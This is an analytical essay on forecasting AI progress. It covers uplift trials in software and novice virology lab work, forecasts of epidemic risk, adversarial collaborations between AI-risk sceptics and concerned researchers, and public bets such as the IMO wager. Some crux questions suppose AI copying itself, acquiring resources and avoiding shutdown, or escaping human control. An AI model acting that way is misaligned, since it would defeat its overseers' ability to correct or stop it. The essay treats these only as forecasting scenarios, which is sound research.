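METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants all spent eight hours making the same program run faster, using either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer model, Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design removes the problem of withheld tasks, but because it compares two models with each other, it can't resolve a forecast about how much AI helps compared with no AI.

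### A virology test passed years early

In biology, experts made the opposite error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. Most expected this after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then compared virologists with current models and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025.

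This was a comparison of test scores, not a randomised trial, but the forecasters had also recorded their predictions before seeing the result. Part of their error may have come from misjudging how well the virologists would do. Anyone who expected the virologists to score higher than they did would have forecast too late a date, even with perfect knowledge of AI. The test is very hard for humans. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21.1% as the reference score for human experts, while the Beam model scored 52% on the text-only questions and tied for third among 13 models.

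The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, but 1.5% if AI had matched the virologists by early 2026. To be consistent, an expert who gave both answers must have thought AI had at most a 20% chance of matching them by then (0.3/1.5), because a higher chance would put the overall risk above 0.3%. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

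Taken literally, the experts' answers meant they should have raised their estimate fivefold once o3 passed the test. A later survey by the institute suggests that people didn't do this. After August 2025, a group of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists gave a median of 0.3% for a similar outbreak in 2028, even though this question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two groups differed, so this doesn't prove that anyone ignored their own conditional forecast, but people may well take a test less seriously once a model has passed it.

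### Novices in a laboratory

The later survey was mainly about a randomised trial run by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report that 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models with some safeguards switched off. The main outcome was the percentage who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

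Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the forecasters made their predictions before the results were in. The table shows the median forecasts. The medians for the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those for the superforecasters and those for the virologists.

| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
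| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. If the true success rate with AI had been 16%, as the superforecasters predicted, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been 0.4%. When the researchers planned the trial, they assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

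The trial measured the ratio between the groups much less precisely. Its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes all the forecast ratios in the table. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They then pooled results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data, and estimated that AI made completing the core tasks 1.3 times as likely, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.4. People with AI also got further through most of the intermediate steps, and 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it.

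Which group forecast best therefore depends on the measure. The superforecasters were closest to the success rates, but the virologists' ratio of 1.3 matches the pooled estimate. Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the groups, although the superforecasters had the lowest forecasts and the virologists the highest in more than 75% of the resampled datasets.

### Test scores and practical help

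The experts overestimated how much AI would help developers and novices in the two trials. But AI passed the virology test years earlier than they expected, and most of the benchmark forecasts in the previous two sections also underestimated it. One explanation is that AI's test scores have improved faster than its usefulness in practice, so people who judge usefulness by test scores expect too much.

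The biology studies come close to testing this directly. The novices had access to models including o3, which had already matched the virologists on the VCT, yet access to AI didn't noticeably increase the number who completed the core tasks. But *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that on tasks done entirely on a computer, people with limited training could perform at or above expert level with AI. Novices can evidently get useful answers from a model, at least when they don't also have to do the physical work those answers describe.

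Manual skill is probably not the only explanation, however. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave novices wrong DNA sequences and materials, which are errors of knowledge. They also suggest that novices may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

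Software has a similar gap. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that an AI agent working alone could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation and tests. Such code would pass a benchmark that only checks whether it runs, but a project's maintainers would send it back. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* describes a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard, in which AI increased the amount of code by 30% but didn't significantly increase the amount of completed software. The average review time grew from 7 days to more than 10.

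But the gap between tests and practice can't explain all of the forecasting errors, because the forecasters also overestimated how many novices would succeed without AI. They probably underestimated the difficulty of the tasks. Forecasters may also expect too much from almost any intervention. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) examined 100 research projects, 66 of which had results, and found that forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average. To separate this general tendency from a mistake about AI, researchers could ask the same people to forecast trials of AI tools and of other aids, such as a training course.

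In one case, experts may have underestimated AI's practical effect. From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

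This evidence is weaker than a trial's because there was no control group and METR measured progress with benchmarks, which may overstate real improvement. METR also reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Still, the evidence is a reason not to replace "experts underestimate AI" with "experts overestimate its usefulness".

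### What one trial can show about forecasters

All 88 experts forecast the outcome of the same METR trial, so their forecasts amount to one test of expert opinion. Suppose experts' average forecasts have no consistent bias, but typically miss by 30 percentage points in either direction because every trial has its own peculiarities. They would then miss by 57 points or more, as the machine-learning experts did, about 6% of the time. Asking another thousand experts about the same trial wouldn't help distinguish this kind of bad luck from a lasting bias.

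A single trial is also a poor basis for ranking forecasters, because when the effect turns out to be small or negative, whoever predicted the smallest effect looks best. The superforecasters' success in the laboratory trial may reflect the same caution that helped them on climate questions in the 2022 tournament but hurt them on AI questions. Parry and colleagues scored 12 questions, and the most accurate fifth of forecasters consisted of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. But the questions all came from one study, so they were far from independent.

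One trial can show how wrong a particular group of experts was about a particular use of AI, and METR's trial does this well for experienced developers with early-2025 tools. METR's trial can't show that the same experts would be wrong about beginners, or about small new projects, where Becker and colleagues think AI might have saved a lot of time. DellaVigna and Vivalt's collection is better suited to judging forecasters because it covers many different interventions. They found that the average forecast was too high but still a good guide to the actual effect, and that expertise in a field didn't improve accuracy.

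The laboratory forecasters may have relied too heavily on one trial. Three months after the first survey, 65 of them answered again, having seen the results and each other's forecasts. Their median forecast of the AI group's success rate in a 2026 repeat with newer models was 7%, and half of the answers were between 6% and 7.5%. For a 2030 repeat, the median was only 11%. But the trial's four successes out of 77 are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%, even before allowing for better models.

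## Collaborations between forecasters who disagree

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design and carry out a test together. Usually they run separate tests of each other's claims, and each can dismiss the other's test as unfair. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration as an alternative to trading critical papers. In 2001 he and Ralph Hertwig published an early example, on whether people make fewer errors about probability when a question asks "how many out of 100?" instead of about a single case. Barbara Mellers, later one of the leaders of the Good Judgment Project, was the arbiter.

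Under their rules, each side says before the experiment which results would change its mind at least a little, and the arbiter writes this down so that nobody can misremember it. The arbiter also controls the data and can publish even if one side withdraws. Both sides accept beforehand that the first experiment will probably settle nothing, and each may propose another. Philip Tetlock has since promoted the method at the University of Pennsylvania. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, emphasises that each side must describe the other's view fairly and that both must agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

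Forecasters with different views on what AI will have done by 2100 cannot settle their disagreement by experiment. They can only look for cruxes, which are questions that can be answered sooner and whose answers would change their minds.

### Months of argument in 2022

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, months of argument did little to narrow the disagreement between AI experts and superforecasters. At the end, the experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

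Readers of the results suggested that the tournament hadn't been a fair test of persuasion. The blog Astral Codex Ten said that many participants had probably never properly encountered the arguments for AI risk, and that discussing them for a few months alongside a dozen other topics probably wasn't enough to absorb them. Damien Laird, a participant, recalled that his team wrote fewer comments and messages over time.

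### Eight weeks in 2023

Rosenberg and colleagues designed a follow-up to answer these objections and ran it in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. They also recruited 11 AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field, whom they expected to give an AI catastrophe more than a 10% chance. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of this second group. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study in 2025.

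The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below 1 million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year. One sceptic changed their forecast twice after thinking harder about what the definition covered.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and then tried to find cruxes, usually with a moderator. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why AI might make this the most important century in history, and most of them attended three question sessions with AI risk experts. The concerned group had no equivalent programme, so the project tested more thoroughly whether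 sceptics could be persuaded than whether concerned participants could.

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks the organisers turned about 11 of the most promising into forecast questions. Participants spent up to ten minutes on each of these 33 quick questions. They spent about an hour on each of another four questions, some of which were reworded versions of quick ones.

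By the end, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, while five sceptics raised theirs and four lowered them. The gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because concerned participants became less worried.

However, three of those six said their reason was how governments and the public had responded to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians had begun to discuss regulation. Another of the six had found evidence that our species was less to blame for the extinction of other human species than they had thought. No control group made forecasts over the same two months without talking to the other side, so nobody can say how much the discussions contributed.

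### How to measure a crux

One sceptic realised during a call that they saw a 50% chance of changing their forecast within seven years, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. They concluded that their forecast was already too low and multiplied it by ten. This was the right response, because a consistent forecaster's present probability is the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. If *U* is the catastrophe and *C* is the crux,

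P(*U*) = P(*C*) × P(*U* if *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(*U* if not *C*)

Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the first three of these probabilities directly and used P(not *C*) = 1 − P(*C*) to calculate the last. Suppose Alice gives a catastrophe a 20% chance and gives AI a 35% chance of learning to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If AI does learn this, she will raise her forecast of a catastrophe to 28%. If it doesn't, her forecast must be (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28)/0.65, or 15.7%.

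The value of information is how far a person expects the answer to move them:

VOI = P(*C*) × KL(P(*U* if *C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × KL(P(*U* if not *C*), P(*U*))

KL(*p*, *q*) = *p* log₁₀(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₁₀((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the improvement in log score that someone who now believes *p* expects from reporting *p* instead of their old forecast *q*. For Alice it is 0.0080 if AI gains these abilities and 0.0027 if it doesn't, so the value of information is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 = 0.0045. Knowing the answer to the question she is forecasting would be worth 0.217 to her, so the crux provides about 2% of the most she could learn.

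Dividing by the maximum matters because a confident forecaster has little left to learn. Perfect information is worth 0.24 to someone who gives a 25% probability but only 0.0034 to someone who gives 0.1%.

The value of discrimination is how much closer the answer is expected to bring two people. Let *a* and *b* be their present forecasts, *a*₁ and *b*₁ their forecasts if the crux happens, and *a*₀ and *b*₀ their forecasts if it doesn't. Then

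VOD = D(*a*, *b*) − [*m* × D(*a*₁, *b*₁) + (1 − *m*) × D(*a*₀, *b*₀)]

D is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. For yes-or-no questions, this equals the difference between the two probabilities multiplied by the difference between their log₁₀ odds. The two people usually disagree about how likely the crux is, so *m* is a compromise probability whose odds are the geometric mean of their two odds.

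In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice gives AGI a 99% chance and Bob gives it 1%. Both would give disaster a 60% chance if AGI arrives. Without AGI, Alice would still say 60% and Bob would say 0.4%. Their forecasts of disaster are therefore 60% and 1%, and their disagreement, D, is 1.28. D falls to 0 if AGI arrives and rises to 1.53 if it doesn't. The compromise probability of AGI is 50%, so the expected D is about 0.77 and the value of discrimination is about 0.52, or 40% of their disagreement.

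The formula also implies that a crux can be expected to bring two people together only if they disagree about how likely it is. If they give it the same probability, the average gap between their later forecasts can't be smaller than the present gap, because each person's present forecast is already the average of their two later ones. The value of discrimination is then zero or negative.

The expected change in the gap also depends on whether the crux would be good or bad news. Sceptics near 0.1% can hardly move in percentage points, so most of the change comes from the concerned side. If concerned people think a piece of bad news is more likely than sceptics do, a compromise probability for that news is lower than their own. Under the compromise, their estimate of the risk should fall on average, and the gap should shrink. If the crux is good news that they think is more likely than sceptics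 do, the compromise is again lower than their own probability, so their estimate of the risk should rise on average and the gap should grow.

### The cruxes they found

The table shows the median answers for some of the cruxes that mattered most to one group or the other. At the start, the groups' median forecasts of catastrophe were 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
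|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
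| AI decides or heavily influences an election on its own initiative | 2% | 20% | 0.3% | 1% |

Each group's most informative crux was whether people it trusted would change their minds. News about alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, would give the median concerned participant 2.4% of the maximum information and the median sceptic none. News about superforecasters would give the median sceptic 1.2% and the median concerned participant 0.4%. Participants probably assumed that people who reason as they do would change their minds only if there were good new evidence, and weren't planning simply to defer to them. But such a crux doesn't identify that evidence, which is what an outsider most wants to know.

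The question about METR did the most to narrow the disagreement between the groups. Counting both of its versions, it was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The median pair were "Blake", a sceptic at 0.2%, and "Yael", a concerned participant at 22.9%. Blake gave METR's finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, and the compromise between them was 22%. If METR reported these abilities, Yael's forecast would rise to 30.5% and the gap would grow from 22.7 points to about 30. Otherwise, Yael's forecast would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19.

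The expected reduction in their disagreement, measured by D, is 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues report this as 1.2 percentage points, which is 5.35% of 22.7, but averaging the two later gaps directly gives a reduction of about 1.0. They converge almost entirely because Yael becomes less worried if nothing happens. The expected reduction was larger for pairs who disagreed more about the crux itself. For example, "Flint" gave METR's finding a 1% chance and "Riley" gave it 55%, and learning the answer should reduce their disagreement by 23%.

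The question about alignment researchers' estimates had the opposite effect. Riley gave catastrophe a 30% chance, which would fall to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Riley's partner in the median pair, a sceptic whose estimate was near zero, wouldn't change it either way. Because Riley thought the researchers were more likely to halve their estimates than the sceptic did, the expected disagreement grew by about 10%. A question about whether the US government would adopt at least four of twelve proposed AI policies increased disagreement for the same reason.

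Six questions had no value for the median person in either group. One was whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030. Some participants pointed out that growth had been that high in the late 1990s without AI. Another was whether the government would require AI systems to be tested before release. The concerned group gave this an 80% chance and the sceptics 10%, but even a large disagreement is no use as a crux if neither side thinks the event matters.

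Participants also disagreed about what some events would mean. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would indicate greater danger, eight thought it would indicate less, and four saw no difference. Some reasoned that an economy growing that fast must contain dangerously capable AI, while others reasoned that people must have learned to control AI.

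None of these numbers is very reliable. With 11 people in each group, much of the ranking of cruxes could be due to chance, although the concerned group's top few stayed near the top when Rosenberg and colleagues resampled the participants. Answers also depended on how long people thought. Given ten minutes to consider a scenario in which AI caused two disasters, the second larger than the first, the median concerned participant said they would raise their forecast to 37%. After an hour on a nearly identical question, the median answer was 17%, below their original forecast. Concerned participants also rarely expected new policies to change their minds much, yet some of them gave policy responses as their main reason for changing their forecasts during the project.

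### Why the gap remained

Misunderstanding can explain only a little of the disagreement. In a survey at the end, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's summary of the other's case was close to what the other group wrote. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" that poor engagement did not cause the disagreement, but their conclusion calls it "strong evidence". "Moderate" seems fairer, since the organisers compared the lists themselves and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

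That omission matters because the two sides broke the problem down in opposite ways. Many sceptics listed the steps that would have to go wrong for everyone to die. Five steps with a 30% chance each give a risk of 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Some concerned participants listed the things that would have to go right for people to survive. Five of those with a 95% chance each give a risk of 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. These numbers are invented, but they show that two plausible-looking lists can produce almost the whole gap between the groups. Multiplying is correct only if each step's probability takes the earlier steps into account. For instance, an AI that has already escaped human control is more likely to succeed at whatever it tries next.

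The two sides probably disagreed more because of their starting assumptions than because of their evidence. After eight weeks they had heard much the same arguments, although one concerned participant, who thought the forum was too public, declined to discuss in detail how existing methods might lead to superintelligence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that dramatic predictions about technology usually fail, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Nothing that happened in those eight weeks could show which historical comparison was better.

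Rosenberg and colleagues also suggest that concerned participants put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned this. One asked whether the group reasons this way about everything or only about AI, which might be special pleading. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a change from past trends has to explain why, while a sceptic can just point to the record. A third replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good excuse for making them, and that an argument's failure to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is strong evidence against it. This last point is less convincing because those records don't cover AI, and superforecasters did worse than experts on AI in the 2022 tournament.

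Part of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with a median probability of 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

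The next table gives each group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, the loss of more than half the population, or very low human well-being.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

(Medians don't have to add up to 100%, and the sceptics' add up to about 110%.)

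Over a thousand years, the groups gave similar chances of a bad outcome, 40% and 30%. They agreed less than these figures suggest, because they feared different things. In the sceptics' median answers for this century, most of the risk came from AI making life miserable and hardly any from extinction, while for the concerned group extinction was the largest part. Forecasts for the year 3023 are also practically untestable.

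The simplest explanation for why participants' views changed so little may be how they were chosen. The sceptics had already spent months in the 2022 tournament hearing arguments for AI risk and had still given extinction less than a 1% chance, so the organisers had in effect selected people whom such arguments don't persuade. Many of the concerned participants worked on AI safety and had presumably heard the usual objections. The result is good evidence that committed opponents rarely persuade each other in two months, but much weaker evidence about how an undecided economist or programmer would respond to the same discussions.

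The disagreement may also matter less for policy than one would expect from the numbers. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die as to a 25% chance.

### Cruxes before 2030

Most of the questions resolve in 2030, and many can resolve earlier only if the answer is yes. The mathematics question, which may be among the first to resolve, asks whether AI will be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the remaining Hilbert problems or a Millennium Prize Problem. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. If Todd is right that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, a panel would still have to agree that the key ideas came from the AI. Even a yes would do little to settle the dispute, because the question had no informational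 value for the median sceptic and little for the median concerned participant.

Another crux is whether AI will forecast more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters in 2030. The concerned group gave this a 33% chance and the sceptics 19%. Both estimates look low, since the best AI systems performed about as well as human forecasters in 2026. If AI does outperform the team, both groups would become slightly more worried.

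The METR question could be harder to settle than it looks. A yes requires an evaluator to conclude that AI has all three abilities, in real conditions or close imitations of them. One sceptic objected that a model might pass "only barely", or might have the abilities without ever using them to harm anyone. Both sides could therefore agree that the answer was yes but still argue about whether it was the alarming result they had imagined in 2023.

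### Separating AI progress from its effects

Two economists may expect different growth because they disagree about how capable AI will become, or about what capable AI will do to the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used conditional forecasts to separate these two sources of disagreement, surveying academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public.

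Respondents first forecast economic quantities such as US growth and the share of adults working or looking for work. They then gave probabilities for three scenarios, much like LEAP's, of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast the same economic quantities again under each one. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people would use it.

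The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, yet the median respondent in every group expected economic growth of only 2.5% a year. Government and private forecasters typically expect about 2% in the medium run. In the rapid scenario, economists expected growth of 3.5%, with the share of adults in the labour force falling from 62% to 55% by 2050. Their forecasts varied much more in that scenario than overall.

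A variance decomposition shows where such a spread comes from. Suppose four economists all expect 2% growth without rapid progress. Two give rapid progress a 20% chance and two give it 60%. Within each pair, one expects 3% growth if progress is rapid and the other expects 7%. Their overall forecasts are 2.2%, 3.0%, 2.6% and 5.0%, with a variance of 1.16. If all four agreed that rapid progress had a 40% chance, the variance would be 0.64. If they agreed that rapid progress would bring 5% growth, it would be 0.36. Disagreement about AI's effects therefore accounts for 55% of the variance and disagreement about progress for 31%. The other 14% arises because each forecast multiplies the chance of rapid progress by the extra growth it would bring.

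Karger and colleagues found that disagreement in the experts' long-run forecasts was mostly about the economic effects of highly capable AI and less about the pace of AI progress. This contradicts Cunningham's (2025) earlier argument that pace was the main source. Differences between groups, such as economists and AI company employees, were small compared with differences within them.

The scenarios don't fully separate disagreements about AI progress from disagreements about economic effects, because they end in 2030 and many of the forecasts are for 2050. Two people who both assume rapid progress until 2030 may disagree about whether it will then continue for 20 years or stall. A decomposition based on these scenarios would count that as a disagreement about economic effects, although it is about AI progress. Forecasts for 2030 are less affected by this problem and easier to check, though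 only for the scenario that comes closest to what happens.

If economists disagree mainly about AI's effects, they would learn more from industries where AI can already do much of the work than from higher benchmark scores. They could predict what will happen to output, wages and hiring in those industries.

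## Public disputes with predictions fixed in advance

Most arguments about AI take place on blogs and social media, without a moderator or weeks of paid discussion. Occasionally the people involved write down predictions that can be checked later. Each dispute is a single case, usually between people who enjoy arguing in public, so it can show who was closer on one question but not which kind of forecaster is better in general.

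### Making a dispute checkable

To turn an argument into a pre-registered disagreement, two people need to do six things before the evidence arrives:

1. Agree on one outcome, worded the same way for both.
2. Each record a probability for it, and check that the two probabilities are far enough apart to matter.
3. Name the source that will report the outcome.
4. Choose an arbiter for unclear cases.
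5. Set a date.
6. Each write down what they would conclude from a yes and from a no.

Few public disputes include all six. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a bet between three people who think AI may soon transform the economy, including the philosopher William MacAskill, and two who doubt it, including the economist Benjamin Moll. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, real US GDP per person is at least 15% above its highest level from a year or more before.

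The wording is unusually careful. The bet specifies the exact government data series and measures growth from the previous peak, so that recoveries from recessions don't count. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 90 and rose to 104 a year later, it would have grown 16% in that year but would be only 4% above its peak. If an estimate falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, both sides wait for the government's third estimate. If official statistics ever count AI systems as part of the population, the bet will still count only humans. The weakest term is that the parties will choose an arbiter only if a dispute arises, when each side will know which candidates favour it.

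The terms also don't state how likely either side thought explosive growth was. The fast-growth side staked $60,000 against $240,000, which is a good bet for anyone who gives explosive growth more than a 20% chance and a bad one for anyone who gives it less. If the two sides believe 25% and 15%, explosive growth would favour the first side by 25 to 15, or about 1.7 to 1. If they believe 60% and 1%, it would favour the first side by 60 to 1.

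This number is the likelihood ratio, the probability that one side gave to what happened divided by the probability that the other side gave it. Onlookers can multiply their earlier odds by the ratio to get their new odds. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a smaller bet that does record both beliefs. One writer gives a crash by the end of 2026 about a 25% chance and the other gives it about 4%. A crash would move an undecided onlooker from 50% to 86% in favour of the first writer, and no crash would move them to 56% in favour of the second. However, the second writer expects that if they lose, it will most likely be because of an oddity that has little to do with their argument, such as fraud at one of the three companies in the criteria.

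### The Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021 Paul Christiano debated AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. One of their disagreements was whether AI would advance gradually or make a sudden leap to superhuman ability. They had trouble finding a prediction on this that could be tested soon. Yudkowsky listed several events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years, but these could be decades away. They settled for predicting whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

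Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records his and Yudkowsky's predictions on whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would win gold there between 2022 and 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" and that he would need to think more before saying how much higher. After emailing him, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's prediction as exactly 16%.

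In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A commenter on Christiano's post reports that he confirmed the result. Success favoured Yudkowsky by 16 to 8, or 2 to 1, which moves an undecided reader from 50% to 67% in his favour. Failure would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, moving the same reader to 52%. Christiano had published these stakes in advance, as one bit of credit for Yudkowsky or an eighth of a bit for himself. (A bit is a doubling of the odds.)

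Even a long series of such questions would distinguish the two forecasters slowly. If Yudkowsky's 16% were the correct probability every time, he would gain an average of 0.05 bits of evidence per question, because frequent small losses would cancel most of the rare large gains. An undecided reader could expect to be 95% confident in him only after about 85 independent questions.

The ratio also compares only Yudkowsky and Christiano. Soon after a prediction market on the dispute opened, one trader's bets lowered the price from 58% to 40%. Anyone who had kept a forecast of 40% would have beaten Yudkowsky by 2.5 to 1. But the domain experts in the 2022 tournament gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold by July 2025, so Christiano's forecast was not unusual.

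Christiano also said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a sudden leap from 30% to 50%. If these numbers were consistent with his 8% forecast for a medal, four years without one would have lowered the two probabilities only slightly, to 23.7% and 28.3%.

Christiano also noted that the result would mainly test his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and would have little bearing on whether progress is gradual in areas that attract heavy investment. He originally wrote that, if AI won, Yudkowsky should get twice his weight as a forecaster. A commenter replied that 1.05 times would be more reasonable, because neither man had spent much effort on the question, and Christiano agreed that doubling was too much. The same objection applies to the 67%, which is correct for choosing between two forecasts about a contest,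 but a reader choosing between two views of AI should move much less. By the time AI won, one reader had forgotten what the original disagreement was about.

### "Gold medal" and "hardest problem"

The same contest could have produced a different winner under slightly different wording.

| Wording | Christiano's probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gold by an AI built before the contest | 8% | Yes |
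| Gold on the 2025 problems, attempted by the end of 2025 | About 10% | Yes |
| Gold by an AI made open-source before the contest | Not given | No |
| The hardest problem, solved by an AI built before the contest | 4% | No |

The open-source condition came from an existing challenge, and Yudkowsky had set it aside as a "foolish little real-world obstacle". The second row reflects a misunderstanding. Early in the exchange both men said "the end of 2025", and Christiano adopted the stricter wording only later. Before the 2025 contest, he wrote on the page of Manifold's prediction market on the dispute, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he would not object much if Yudkowsky claimed victory on the looser version, but that they would then have been predicting different events.

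He also published rules there. The AI would get the same 4.5 hours as human contestants for each day's problems, and would get no partial credit. A company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best one. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

Christiano had fixed a procedure in advance for choosing the hardest problem. It would be problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Otherwise it would be problem 6. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) classifies problem 3 of the 2025 contest as number theory and problem 6 as combinatorics, so the procedure picks problem 6, the only one that both companies' models failed to solve. In 2024, problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, so the procedure picks problem 3. A Google system solved problem 6 that year but not problem 3.

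Christiano was right about the hardest problem but earned no credit against Yudkowsky, because Yudkowsky had given no probability for it. If Yudkowsky had also given that problem 16%, Christiano would have gained less than a fifth of a bit.

The two outcomes differed partly because the problem set was unusual. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rated the five solved problems 25 or less for difficulty and the sixth 50. According to Epoch AI, only one other contest since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or below. With a more typical set, the same models might have missed gold. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* had called medals "a fickle metric", because the score needed for gold depends on how well humans do.

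Christiano's 8% already allowed for the chance that AI might get lucky with the problems in any of four contests, so such luck doesn't fully excuse his forecast. Before the 2025 result, he wrote that public progress in AI mathematics since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. That percentile is probably a better measure of his error than the medal.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

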